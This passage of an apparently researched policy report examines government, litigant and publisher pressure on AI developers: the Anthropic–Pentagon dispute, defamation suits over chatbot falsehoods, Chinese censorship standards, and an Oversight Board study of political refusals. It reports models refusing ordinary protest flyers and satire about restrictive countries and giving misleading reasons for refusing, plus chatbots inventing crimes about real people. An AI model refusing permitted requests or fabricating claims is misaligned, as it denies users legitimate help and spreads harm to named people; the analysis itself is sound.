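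On due process, Lin found that a hearing could have corrected a basic mistake. Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the company had no access to deployed models. The government later dropped this claim and argued instead that Anthropic might hide changes in a future version. Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. There was no sign that he had considered milder measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, instead of from the under secretary for intelligence. Anthropic lost only its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

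### Where the dispute stands in December 2026

MeriTalk reported that Lin's ruling permanently blocks the designation under the 2010 law but leaves the department free to choose another vendor. The ruling also covers Trump's order and Hegseth's ban. Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the government was expected to appeal. The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves the exclusion under the 2018 law in place, so the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its supply chain.

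On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

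The ruling may affect companies that it doesn't bind. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Some parts of the government have moved closer to the company. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

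### What rivals agreed to

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day the department cut off Anthropic. Lin's order does not quote OpenAI's contract, but it mentions a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had allegedly agreed on. Amodei dismissed the layer as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. If the account of a safety layer is right, OpenAI relied at least partly on safeguards around its model, whereas Anthropic wanted a written ban. But Amodei was an angry competitor, and a safety layer could restrict the military more or less than a ban, depending on what it blocks and who controls it.

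Hegseth's January order suggests that any new contract with OpenAI, Google or xAI would have to allow every lawful use. He also told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, though he had an obvious reason to say this while negotiating. Rivals probably accepted the term that Anthropic refused, but without the contracts it is unclear what exceptions or safeguards came with it.

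### Should a vendor decide which lawful uses to allow?

The department's supporters argue that elected officials should make military decisions. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Vague limits may also leave commanders unsure during an operation whether a task counts as mass surveillance under Anthropic's policy.

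Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting gives this argument some support. He said Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. That would come close to the "veto power" Hegseth complained about, although Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

The argument for Anthropic is that a supplier may decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe or wrong. A model can be too unreliable for a use that is legal, and Anthropic had tested Claude. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another vendor.

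The two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful uses of technology the military depends on. That is a good reason to end Anthropic's contract. It may also be a good reason to bar Claude from products that contractors build for the military, since the same limits could otherwise return through a subcontractor. But it doesn't justify stopping a contractor from using Claude in unrelated work or removing it from the Treasury.

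Some members of Congress want to write rules for the military's use of AI. If Congress passed a law on mass surveillance, elected officials would have set the limit, and Anthropic might have less reason to keep its own ban. Congress could also decide when a weapon may fire without human approval, but engineers would still have to determine whether Claude can tell a soldier from a civilian.

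## Complaints and lawsuits by publishers and public figures

Publishers and public figures can complain, sue or ask a regulator to act for them, but they cannot blacklist a developer as the Pentagon did. Some want a developer to correct a factual error, such as a report that a living man has shot himself, while others want it to change a judgement, such as which newspapers belong in a news feed.

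### The BBC and Apple's false headlines

In December 2024 Apple launched a feature in Britain that used AI to group and shorten iPhone notifications. Within days it shortened a BBC notification to "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was under arrest for the murder of the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* explained that the summary made it seem the BBC had published the claim. Willison noted that the same feature shortened a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested".

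The BBC asked Apple to fix the problem, and Apple at first declined to comment, according to Silicon UK's *BBC Complains To Apple Over Misleading AI-Generated Headlines*. In January 2025, about a month after the complaint, Apple suspended the summaries for news apps.

The BBC's complaint probably contributed to Apple's decision, because the suspension came soon afterwards and dealt with exactly what the BBC had objected to. But the feature had also garbled another publisher's headline, and Apple had its own reasons to stop a new product from embarrassing it.

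Apple stopped the errors without making the model more accurate. Willison understood that the summaries came from a small model running on the phone, which Apple could switch off for one type of app much faster than it could retrain.

### Starbuck's settlement with Meta

Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta in April 2025. He alleged that its chatbot, Meta AI, had repeatedly and falsely said he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

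Starbuck and Meta settled that August. A CNN report carried by KION, a Californian television station, quoted a joint statement in which Starbuck and Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said they would work together on "ideological and political bias". Starbuck declined to say whether Meta had paid him, according to Libertarian Guide's *AI Libel Suit by Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Against Meta Settles*.

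This settlement gave Starbuck a role in how Meta handles political bias, which is largely a matter of judgement. The error concerned a question of fact, whether he was at the Capitol, and Meta could have corrected the answer and paid him damages instead. Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim* reported that Starbuck told Fox News Digital that his and Meta's work on AI training "could become an industry standard".

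Starbuck's effect on Meta is hard to tell. In the joint statement, he and Kaplan said Meta had made "tremendous strides" on accuracy and bias since it began talking to him, but both men had an interest in saying so. Meta had ended its diversity programmes in January and announced in April that it wanted to remove bias from its models, which it said had historically leaned left. The company was therefore moving towards Starbuck's position months before it settled, and no public test seems to show whether its models changed afterwards.

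### When a false answer is defamation

Defamation is a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) wrote that a plaintiff in Delaware must show that the statement was defamatory, referred to the plaintiff, reached a third party who would understand it as defamatory, and caused injury. An insulting opinion, such as a low ranking for a president, is usually not enough.

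Public figures must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff has to show this about the people responsible for the publication.

A requirement to prove what the publisher knew suits a newspaper, where a reporter writes the story and an editor approves it, but usually nobody at a chatbot company sees an answer before the user does. OpenAI won a Georgia case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in 2025 partly because the plaintiff had no evidence that anyone at the company could have known ChatGPT's answer would probably be false. OpenAI had also warned users that ChatGPT could make mistakes.

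A person can strengthen a claim by telling the company about the error. If the company could stop the false answer but does nothing, its inaction is evidence of recklessness. But a chatbot can phrase the same falsehood in many ways, and a company that knows about one mistake may not know that the chatbot will repeat it to someone else. Courts have not settled how much a developer must do after such a warning.

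Defamation suits also make it riskier for a developer to argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers as the developer's own speech, because it is then harder to deny responsibility for false answers.

### The case against Google

Starbuck's warnings to Google are central to his second lawsuit. In December 2023 he complained on X that Bard, then Google's chatbot, had linked him to a white supremacist and would argue for his execution when asked. A Google employee contacted him that day, but wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. He sent letters to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

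In October 2025 he sued over 22 answers that Google's AI tools had allegedly given since 14 August. The answers included claims that women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had a criminal record, and that he had shot a man in the leg. Four placed him at the Capitol riot, a falsehood he had also attributed to Meta AI. Google does not argue that any of the answers were true.

On 24 July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the case. Her ruling relies heavily on Delaware's low standard, which requires only that a plaintiff could conceivably win on the facts alleged. Starbuck uses Bard's answers as evidence that Google knew it had a problem. He is not suing over the answers themselves, although Claims Journal (2026) reported that Google might be liable for them.

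Starbuck cites the AI's own output as evidence. He alleges that it generated text saying it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and describing a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google replied that he was asking the court to trust the AI's statements about itself while treating its statements about him as false. Adams called the theory of deliberate bias "sensational" but would not reject it before seeing any evidence.

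Google has the better argument here. A chatbot normally has no access to other people's conversations or its developer's private motives, and a model that generates false claims of criminal convictions can also generate a false confession. Starbuck's letters are much stronger evidence, although neither side has given the court the text of the letters.

The case can now proceed to discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. Starbuck will have to identify people who saw the false answers, because statements made only to him don't count. He says two people approached him in 2025 about things Google's AI had told them, and his lawyer acknowledged that both would probably have to testify. He will also need to show who at Google knew about the errors and what they could have done. The case does not seem to have gone to trial or settled yet.

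Google faces similar claims over AI Overviews, the summaries it puts above search results. James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, alleges that the summaries said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. A federal judge in Illinois let part of his case proceed in September 2026. The next month, Keene alleged that false summaries had kept appearing until at least late September, a year after the case reached federal court, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reported that a German court has held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews and that Google is challenging the ruling.

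### Why settling can be cheaper than winning

A company may settle a defamation case it expects to win. Suppose fighting the case costs *C* in legal fees, the chance of losing is *q*, the damages would be *D*, and a loss would encourage other claims costing *R*. Settling for *S* is cheaper if *S* is less than *C* + *q*(*D* + *R*).

If *C* is $4 million, *q* is 10%, *D* is $5 million and *R* is $50 million (all invented figures), fighting has an expected cost of $9.5 million. The company would save money by settling for $8 million, even with a 90% chance of winning. Settling early can also keep internal emails out of court. If the plaintiff accepts an advisory role in place of some of the money, the deal may cost the company even less.

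The calculation leaves out the value of winning. OpenAI's win in Georgia gave Google a precedent to cite, though Adams found that the precedent did not help Google at such an early stage. A generous settlement may also encourage more people to sue. Starbuck sued Google less than three months after settling with Meta, although he had been complaining about Google since 2023.

Meta may also have had a political reason to settle, since a public partnership with a prominent conservative could help its relations with the Trump administration in a way that a confidential payment could not. This motive is plausible but unconfirmed, because neither side has disclosed how they negotiated the deal.

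### Publishers against AI search summaries

Publishers object to AI Overviews even when the summaries are accurate, because people who read a summary may not visit the site it came from. For years publishers let Google copy their pages, and Google sent them readers in return. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, argues in a federal antitrust lawsuit that Google broke this bargain by using its search monopoly to make publishers supply material for AI features without payment. A publisher that depends on Google for readers can hardly refuse to appear in its search results.

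Penske's claims include "reciprocal dealing", in which a company with market power makes one exchange conditional on another, and illegal tying, in which it forces customers to take two products together. The Fashion Law's *Google Says AI Overviews Aren’t Anticompetitive in Bid to Dismiss PMC Suit* (2026) summarises Google's reply that there was no coercion or harm to competition and that Penske was attacking lawful product improvements. Penske responded in February 2026, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Judge Amit Mehta does not appear to have ruled on Google's motion.

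Publishers got further in Britain. In July 2025 a group of publishers and advertisers complained about AI Overviews to authorities in the UK and the EU, according to Decision Marketing's *CMA forces Google to give publishers greater control*. Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), later designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which allowed it to set rules for the company. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), imposed on 3 June, requires Google to give publishers effective controls over how its generative AI uses their search content and to explain that use clearly. After consulting on its proposals, the regulator extended the opt-out to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model.

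Google had announced in March that it was developing a way for publishers to opt out of AI features in search, and it told the CMA that it expected to launch parts of this in June. Controls for individual pages would take nine months. PPC Land reported that the CMA treated the March announcement as a sign that its rule would not be very burdensome. By acting voluntarily, Google therefore made it easier for the CMA to impose a binding rule.

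Google most likely announced the new controls because of regulatory pressure, since it was already facing the CMA's demands at the time. The publishers' complaints probably mattered too, but the publishers needed an authority that could bind Google.

An opt-out gives publishers a choice about their own material but does not require Google to change its AI's writing or values. It also may not bring back all the lost readers, because Google can still summarise the same news from a competitor that has not opted out. A publisher might therefore gain more if its competitors opted out too.

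### Apple News and the FTC

Conservative outlets in the United States got a different kind of official help. In February 2026 the Media Research Center, the parent group of the researchers who tested the presidential rankings, published a study reporting that none of the top Apple News stories it tracked came from right-leaning outlets. On 11 February FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, that favouring one political side might deceive consumers if it violated Apple's terms of service or went against what consumers reasonably expected. Ferguson added that the agency was not the "speech police", according to Fortune's *Trump’s FTC chief says he’s not the ‘speech police’* (2026).

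The study had serious weaknesses. Semafor's *Apple News’ political honeymoon is over as MAGA ratchets up the pressure* pointed out that the study classed the Wall Street Journal, whose opinion pages lean right, as centrist. Apple News also shows users different stories depending partly on which outlets they follow. AppleInsider objected that the study had missed right-leaning outlets that sometimes appeared in the sections Apple curates. Semafor reported that FTC officials were already drafting their letter when they noticed the study, so it may have sped up the letter rather than prompted it.

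After the letter, right-leaning outlets' share of the top stories rose from zero to 2%, or eight articles over about two and a half weeks, according to NewsBusters' *Apple News After Viral MRC Study, Ups Right-Leaning Outlets Inclusion*. Apple may have made a small concession, or the news may have been different that month. The Media Research Center's president still asked the FTC for a formal investigation in March.

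Apple has a stronger free-speech argument than most AI developers. Human editors choose many of the stories in Apple News, much as newspaper editors choose what goes on the front page. In its published account of the letter, the FTC does not identify any promise by Apple to give each political side equal space.

### NewsGuard and its customers

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news outlets, came under much heavier pressure. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026) linked the FTC's actions to complaints from Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster. But Ferguson also had objections of his own, and in November 2024 he accused NewsGuard of leading advertising boycotts to "censor the speech of conservative and independent media".

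In May 2025 the FTC demanded documents covering nearly all of NewsGuard's work since 2018. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages before it challenged the demand, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. The FTC also approved a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic on terms that effectively stopped Omnicom from using NewsGuard's ratings.

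NewsGuard sued in February 2026, and in April the FTC dropped its demand for documents. By then the FTC had settled with three more advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. The settlement barred them from directing advertisers' spending based on views about news outlets' accuracy or journalistic standards unless an advertiser explicitly asked them to.

The R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* welcomed the withdrawal of the demand, which it argued was clearly unlawful coercion under *Vullo*. NewsGuard's gloomier view seems closer to the truth, because losing access to major customers can hurt a ratings company more than a document request can. A judge refused to suspend the FTC's restrictions because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and in October the D.C. Circuit questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm the company had suffered, according to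 Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. No ruling seems to have followed.

NewsGuard does not appear to have softened its ratings. It sells judgements about news outlets, so changing them under political pressure would damage its product, whereas Apple could stop summarising news and still sell iPhones.

### Errors are easier to prove but not always easier to fix

Anyone can check whether a developer has met a demand to correct an error. They can, for example, ask its chatbot a hundred times whether Starbuck was at the Capitol and count the false answers. There is no such test for a demand to reduce bias, and people who disagree about politics will disagree about whether the developer has met it.

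Complaints about errors have not always led to quick, clear corrections, although developers might be expected to fix errors quickly and resist only changes of judgement. Apple responded to the BBC's complaint by withdrawing the summaries, and Google responded to Senator Blackburn's by removing Gemma from a website, but neither company showed that it had corrected the underlying model. Starbuck and Keene allege that Google continued to make false statements about them long after they complained.

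The feature's value to the company may explain this better than the type of demand does. Apple could easily do without news notification summaries, but AI Overviews and Gemini are central to Google's business. Google could block questions about a particular person, but it would then have to decide who else deserved the same treatment, and a crude block would also hide accurate information.

Meta readily agreed to work on political bias, which is in principle a much larger task than correcting one biography, but it could do so without publicly committing to any measurable result. If Starbuck had obtained a promise that Meta AI would make no false claims about him, a single false answer would have shown that Meta had broken it.

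## Pressure from governments outside the United States

The First Amendment limits what American officials can demand of a chatbot's developer, but many other governments face weaker limits. They can impose binding rules on a model's answers or threaten to block a product that offends them. A government can also influence a model without contacting its developer, because news that it controls ends up in training data. In other cases, a developer may make its model cautious about a country before that country's government demands it. When a chatbot refuses to criticise a king, an outsider usually can't tell which of these is responsible.

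### China's tests for chatbots

China has unusually detailed binding rules. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and prevent content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. The same article bans discrimination and protects privacy, so the rules combine political control with aims many democracies share.

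The measures cover training as well as answers. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the government. By the end of February 2026, 796 services had completed the filing process, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. Officials can suspend a service that refuses to make corrections and can have foreign services blocked for breaking the rules. Western chatbots are blocked in China, according to Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025).

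The Standardization Administration of China's national standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) explains how to test a model. It is formally only a recommendation, but it supports the filing process. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft it, so some developers had a say in how their own models are tested.

The developer first samples each source of training data, rejects any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", and filters the rest. To test the finished model, the developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, which range from subversion to leaking trade secrets. Testers ask the model at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be free of all 31 risks. The US purchasing memorandum on neutrality, by contrast, set no passing score.

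A model could pass that test by refusing to answer anything. To prevent this, the standard adds one set of questions that the model should refuse and another that it should answer. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each set, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the first and no more than 5% of the second. The second set has to include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot that refused every question about Chinese politics would fail. Developers therefore have to train their models on which political questions to answer and how to answer them acceptably.

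An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said the official tests took months of trial and error, according to The Decoder. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published an English translation of the standard, thinks fierce competition may make its stricter parts hard to enforce.

Developers also need a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, which they should update at least weekly. The China Media Project, a research group, saw what looks like this kind of filtering in August 2025, after police beat protesters in the city of Jiangyou. DeepSeek's chatbot began to write about the protests, then deleted the whole answer. Baidu's Ernie instantly displayed what looked like a prepared statement that police protect people's lives and property. When the researchers replaced "Jiangyou" with a Chinese homonym that means "soy sauce", Ernie gave some information about the bullying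 case behind the protests. This suggests a filter had blocked the original wording, because the model itself could find the information.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating the set in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No model from outside China refused more than 2.8% of the time. Some Chinese models also gave false answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

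Chinese training data, which could cause refusals without any pressure on developers, does not seem to be the main reason Chinese models refuse more often than foreign ones. If it were, a model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. Pan and Xu found more refusals in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models. That larger gap narrowed on 30 less sensitive topics, so poor technology is also an unlikely explanation. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the 2023 measures took effect, refused least, although its academic origins could explain that too.

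Pan and Xu caution that their comparison does not prove that regulation caused the refusals. But the law requires developers to restrict this content, and the regulator has said publicly that companies improved their blocking of politically sensitive material during a 2025 enforcement campaign. This evidence makes regulation by far the most likely explanation for much of the gap.

### India and Turkey threaten developers

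In February 2024, two months before voting began in India's general election, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had described Modi's policies that way. The user posted the answer beside Gemini's more guarded answers about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior technology minister, wrote on X that Gemini had violated India's rules for online platforms and parts of its criminal law. Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem and that Gemini could be unreliable on political topics.

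In an advisory on 1 March, the ministry told platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "unreliable" or insufficiently tested AI models to people in India. It also told them to make sure their systems did not threaten the integrity of elections. Start-up founders and investors protested, and lawyers doubted that existing law let the ministry license AI models. Chandrasekhar said the advisory was meant for large platforms. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory, dropping the permission requirement and instead asking companies to label unreliable output.

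The minister's complaint probably contributed to Google's correction, which came almost immediately. But Google was already under pressure over Gemini's politics. That same week, it had stopped the chatbot from generating pictures of people after users mocked its historically inaccurate images.

Google's next step is harder to attribute to pressure from India. On 12 March it said it had begun to restrict Gemini's answers to election questions there. But it had announced in December 2023, before the quarrel over Modi, that it would limit such answers ahead of the many elections due in 2024. Google may have been complying before any government asked, or it may have distrusted its chatbot's accuracy on elections.

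In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that answers users publicly on X, insulted Turkish President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey. Prosecutors in Ankara opened an investigation, and on 9 July a court ordered a block on the offending content. The order covered about 50 posts and left the chatbot itself available, though many headlines called it a ban on Grok.

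xAI deleted posts that week and removed an instruction that had encouraged Grok to make "politically incorrect" claims. The timing fits Turkish pressure, but Grok had also been praising Hitler, which caused outrage around the world and gave xAI a stronger reason to act. The court order explains why people in Turkey could no longer see certain posts. It does not explain the new instructions nearly as well.

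### A ChatGPT for the Emirates

A government can also influence a developer as its business partner. OpenAI is involved with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, in a large data-centre project in the United Arab Emirates. News reports in early 2026 said the two were also working on a version of ChatGPT for the Emirates that would use the local dialect and might restrict some content. OpenAI does not appear to have published the terms, and no public test seems to show whether such a version avoids criticising the country's rulers.

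OpenAI's policy on local versions of its products leaves an important gap by making an exception for local law. In the Model Spec it published in late 2025, the company promised that adapting its own products to a country would not override objectivity, or any other principle ranked above a guideline, except to comply with the law. Under this policy, OpenAI should refuse an Emirati official who only asks for friendlier answers about the government, but it might comply with a law against criticising the government. OpenAI also promised to be open about significant changes it makes because of local laws, especially if they affect human rights. Users will need that openness to know whether a local chatbot has been politically restricted or only translated.

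### Do models protect repressive governments abroad?

Restrictions might spread beyond the countries that impose them. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. One of the models was Meta's, and the Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, gets its money through a trust that Meta funded but does not control.

The researchers used seven kinds of request: a protest flyer, a satirical limerick, three yes-or-no opinions, an argument justifying violence, and a limerick about violence. The requests concerned leaders and institutions in five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The researchers chose four targets in each place and repeated each request five times. In total, they made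 14,000 attempts and received 13,524 answers. They wrote in English and connected from Australia.

On average, the models refused 34% of requests for critical flyers and limericks about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. Refusal rates for the other requests did not differ significantly between the two groups. The models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups and refused more than 90% of the requests involving violence.

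The average hides large differences between models. The Board's report gives these refusal rates for flyers and limericks in its discussion of eight models:

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
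| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Google made both the model that refused 30% of the restrictive requests and one that refused none, which a companywide policy of appeasing foreign governments would not easily explain. Grok's result also weakens the theory that Turkey's pressure had made it less critical of the country's authorities. Eight months after the court order, Grok 4 Fast wrote every critical flyer and limerick requested about them, and none of its 60 opinions about them was favourable. However, the researchers tested the model directly, not the version that answers people on X.

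The models' own explanations do not help identify the cause. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make a flyer against Erdoğan on the grounds that it could not target any political figure "regardless of country", but it made all five flyers the researchers requested against Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro's explanation cited Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which ban insults to the monarchy. The Oversight Board warns that models can give plausible reasons that have little to do with why they refused.

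Local law alone doesn't explain the results for Taiwan, which has strong protections for speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Perhaps the model had learned to treat anything related to Taiwan's dispute with China as sensitive.

The Australian connection is limited evidence because none of the prompts mentioned Australia, and the flyer request began by saying there was a protest in the country concerned. A model could reasonably assume that the user was about to hand out flyers in Bangkok, where doing so might lead to prison. The models did refuse flyers more often than limericks. When they advised against protesting, 57% of their explanations for restrictive places mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive places. A better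 test would add "I live in Brisbane" to half the requests and check whether the models refused those less often.

Refusing out of concern for the user would be kinder than refusing out of deference to a dictator, but someone organising a lawful protest in Brisbane would still not get a flyer. The Board is right to worry about that result whatever the cause. Its estimate of the size of the problem is uncertain, because the thousands of answers concern only ten places. The odds of refusal were an estimated 8.6 times as high for restrictive places, after adjustment for differences between models, places and targets (95% confidence interval 2.75 to 27.1).

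The Board could not determine why the models behaved this way, and it did not show that any government had pressured a developer. It suggested that weak patterns may come from training data and more consistent ones from post-training. Researchers could test this by comparing models before and after post-training, as Bladon and Bent did. If only the post-trained version refused to criticise the Thai king, the developer's choices would probably be the cause, but the comparison would not show whether fear of Thailand motivated those choices.

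### How state media gets into the training data

A government that controls its country's news can influence chatbots without intending to. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) investigated this in six linked studies, five of them on China.

Researchers collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training language models, for documents that shared long passages with these articles. About 3.1 million documents matched, which was 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX and around 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, nearly 24% matched. Only 12% of the matching documents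 came from known government or news sites, so a developer could not remove most of this material by blocking official websites.

Companies do not disclose exactly what they train on, so the team tested commercial models for traces of the articles by giving them the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, which suggests their training data included the text.

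To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained Llama 2, an openly available Meta model, on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web pages also made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the strongest effect. This comparison separates the effect of the government's scripts from that of Chinese writing in general.

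The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine assistants compared the answers, translated into one language, without knowing which language each prompt had been in. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For other questions the figure was about 50%, the rate expected by chance. The pattern also appeared in questions that real users had asked, and in larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude Opus.

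The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its language. The less free a country's press, the more models' answers in the local language tended to favour the government compared with their answers in English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern in a later check with GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

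The experiment with Llama is the best evidence of cause and effect, but Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese text, so the extra articles may have affected it more than they would affect a large commercial model. The international comparison shows only a correlation. Countries with little press freedom differ in many other ways, and people who fear punishment may write favourably about their government even if the state doesn't script what they write. Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is conclusive but argue that state media control best explains the results of all six together. Their explanation seems right for China, where they could trace the text, and plausible elsewhere.

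The researchers consider governments' influence on chatbots so far indirect and unintentional. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reported that they said in a blog post that they had found no evidence of governments deliberately trying to influence chatbots. However, the research gives governments a reason to start trying.

State media probably explains only part of the Oversight Board's results. The Board's researchers wrote in English, where the effect of Chinese state media should be weaker. The models were also less likely to recommend supporting governments in restrictive places. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, refused to make a flyer against Xi Jinping but advised against supporting the Chinese Communist Party, citing human rights. A model that had learned the party's view of itself would be unlikely to give that advice. Llama's refusals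 seem to reflect caution about making protest material more than bias towards the people being criticised.

### When should a developer follow local law?

Countries have good reasons to regulate chatbots. A chatbot that gives a false voting date can cause people to miss an election, and one that makes a false accusation can ruin someone's life, wherever its developer is based. Democracies also disagree about which speech to allow. Germany and France ban Holocaust denial, which the First Amendment generally protects in the US. An American company that ignored such laws would be imposing American rules on voters who had chosen different ones.

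European regulators generally act under published statutes. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and fundamental rights. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover, and they can challenge fines in court. In November 2025 Paris prosecutors added Grok's posts about Auschwitz to an existing investigation of X, after the chatbot claimed in French that the gas chambers had been used for disinfection. The claim was false as well as potentially illegal, so xAI could correct it without making Grok less accurate.

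But a statute can also make a chatbot less truthful. China's measures are published law, and Turkish prosecutors were enforcing the penal code. It matters more whether the law allows people to criticise those in power and whether an independent court can overrule the officials who enforce it. The Oversight Board applies international human rights law, which lets governments restrict incitement to violence but not punish criticism of the authorities. Some governments will object to a body created by an American company applying that standard to their laws, but most of them have signed the treaties behind it.

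A developer that obeys a restrictive law can still limit how far the restriction spreads. Social media companies often hide a post only in the country where it is illegal. A chatbot company could similarly apply a filter or system prompt only to users in Thailand, and tell them which law prevented an answer. A restriction trained into the model is much harder to confine. China's measures cover services for the public in mainland China, but anyone can download DeepSeek's models. The Oversight Board ran DeepSeek-V3 mainly on servers in the United States, without the filters on DeepSeek's own site, and all 60 opinions the model gave about China's leaders and institutions were favourable.

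## How developers turn complaints about bias into training goals and tests

Engineers can do little with a complaint that a chatbot is biased until someone at the company decides what counts as bias. OpenAI and Anthropic have both explained how they define bias, test for it and try to reduce it. Outside researchers who use other definitions have reached quite different conclusions about the same companies' models.

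### From a complaint to a score

Suppose users complain that ChatGPT lectures anyone who wants tighter border controls. Someone has to decide what exactly is wrong with those answers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five faults:

- dismissing the user's view as illegitimate, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes;
- amplifying the political stance in the user's question;
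- presenting a political opinion as the model's own;
- covering one side more fully when the user did not ask for a one-sided answer;
- declining to discuss politics without a good reason.

A lecture about border controls would probably count as dismissing the user's view. The Model Spec already contained the general rule that ChatGPT should be objective by default.

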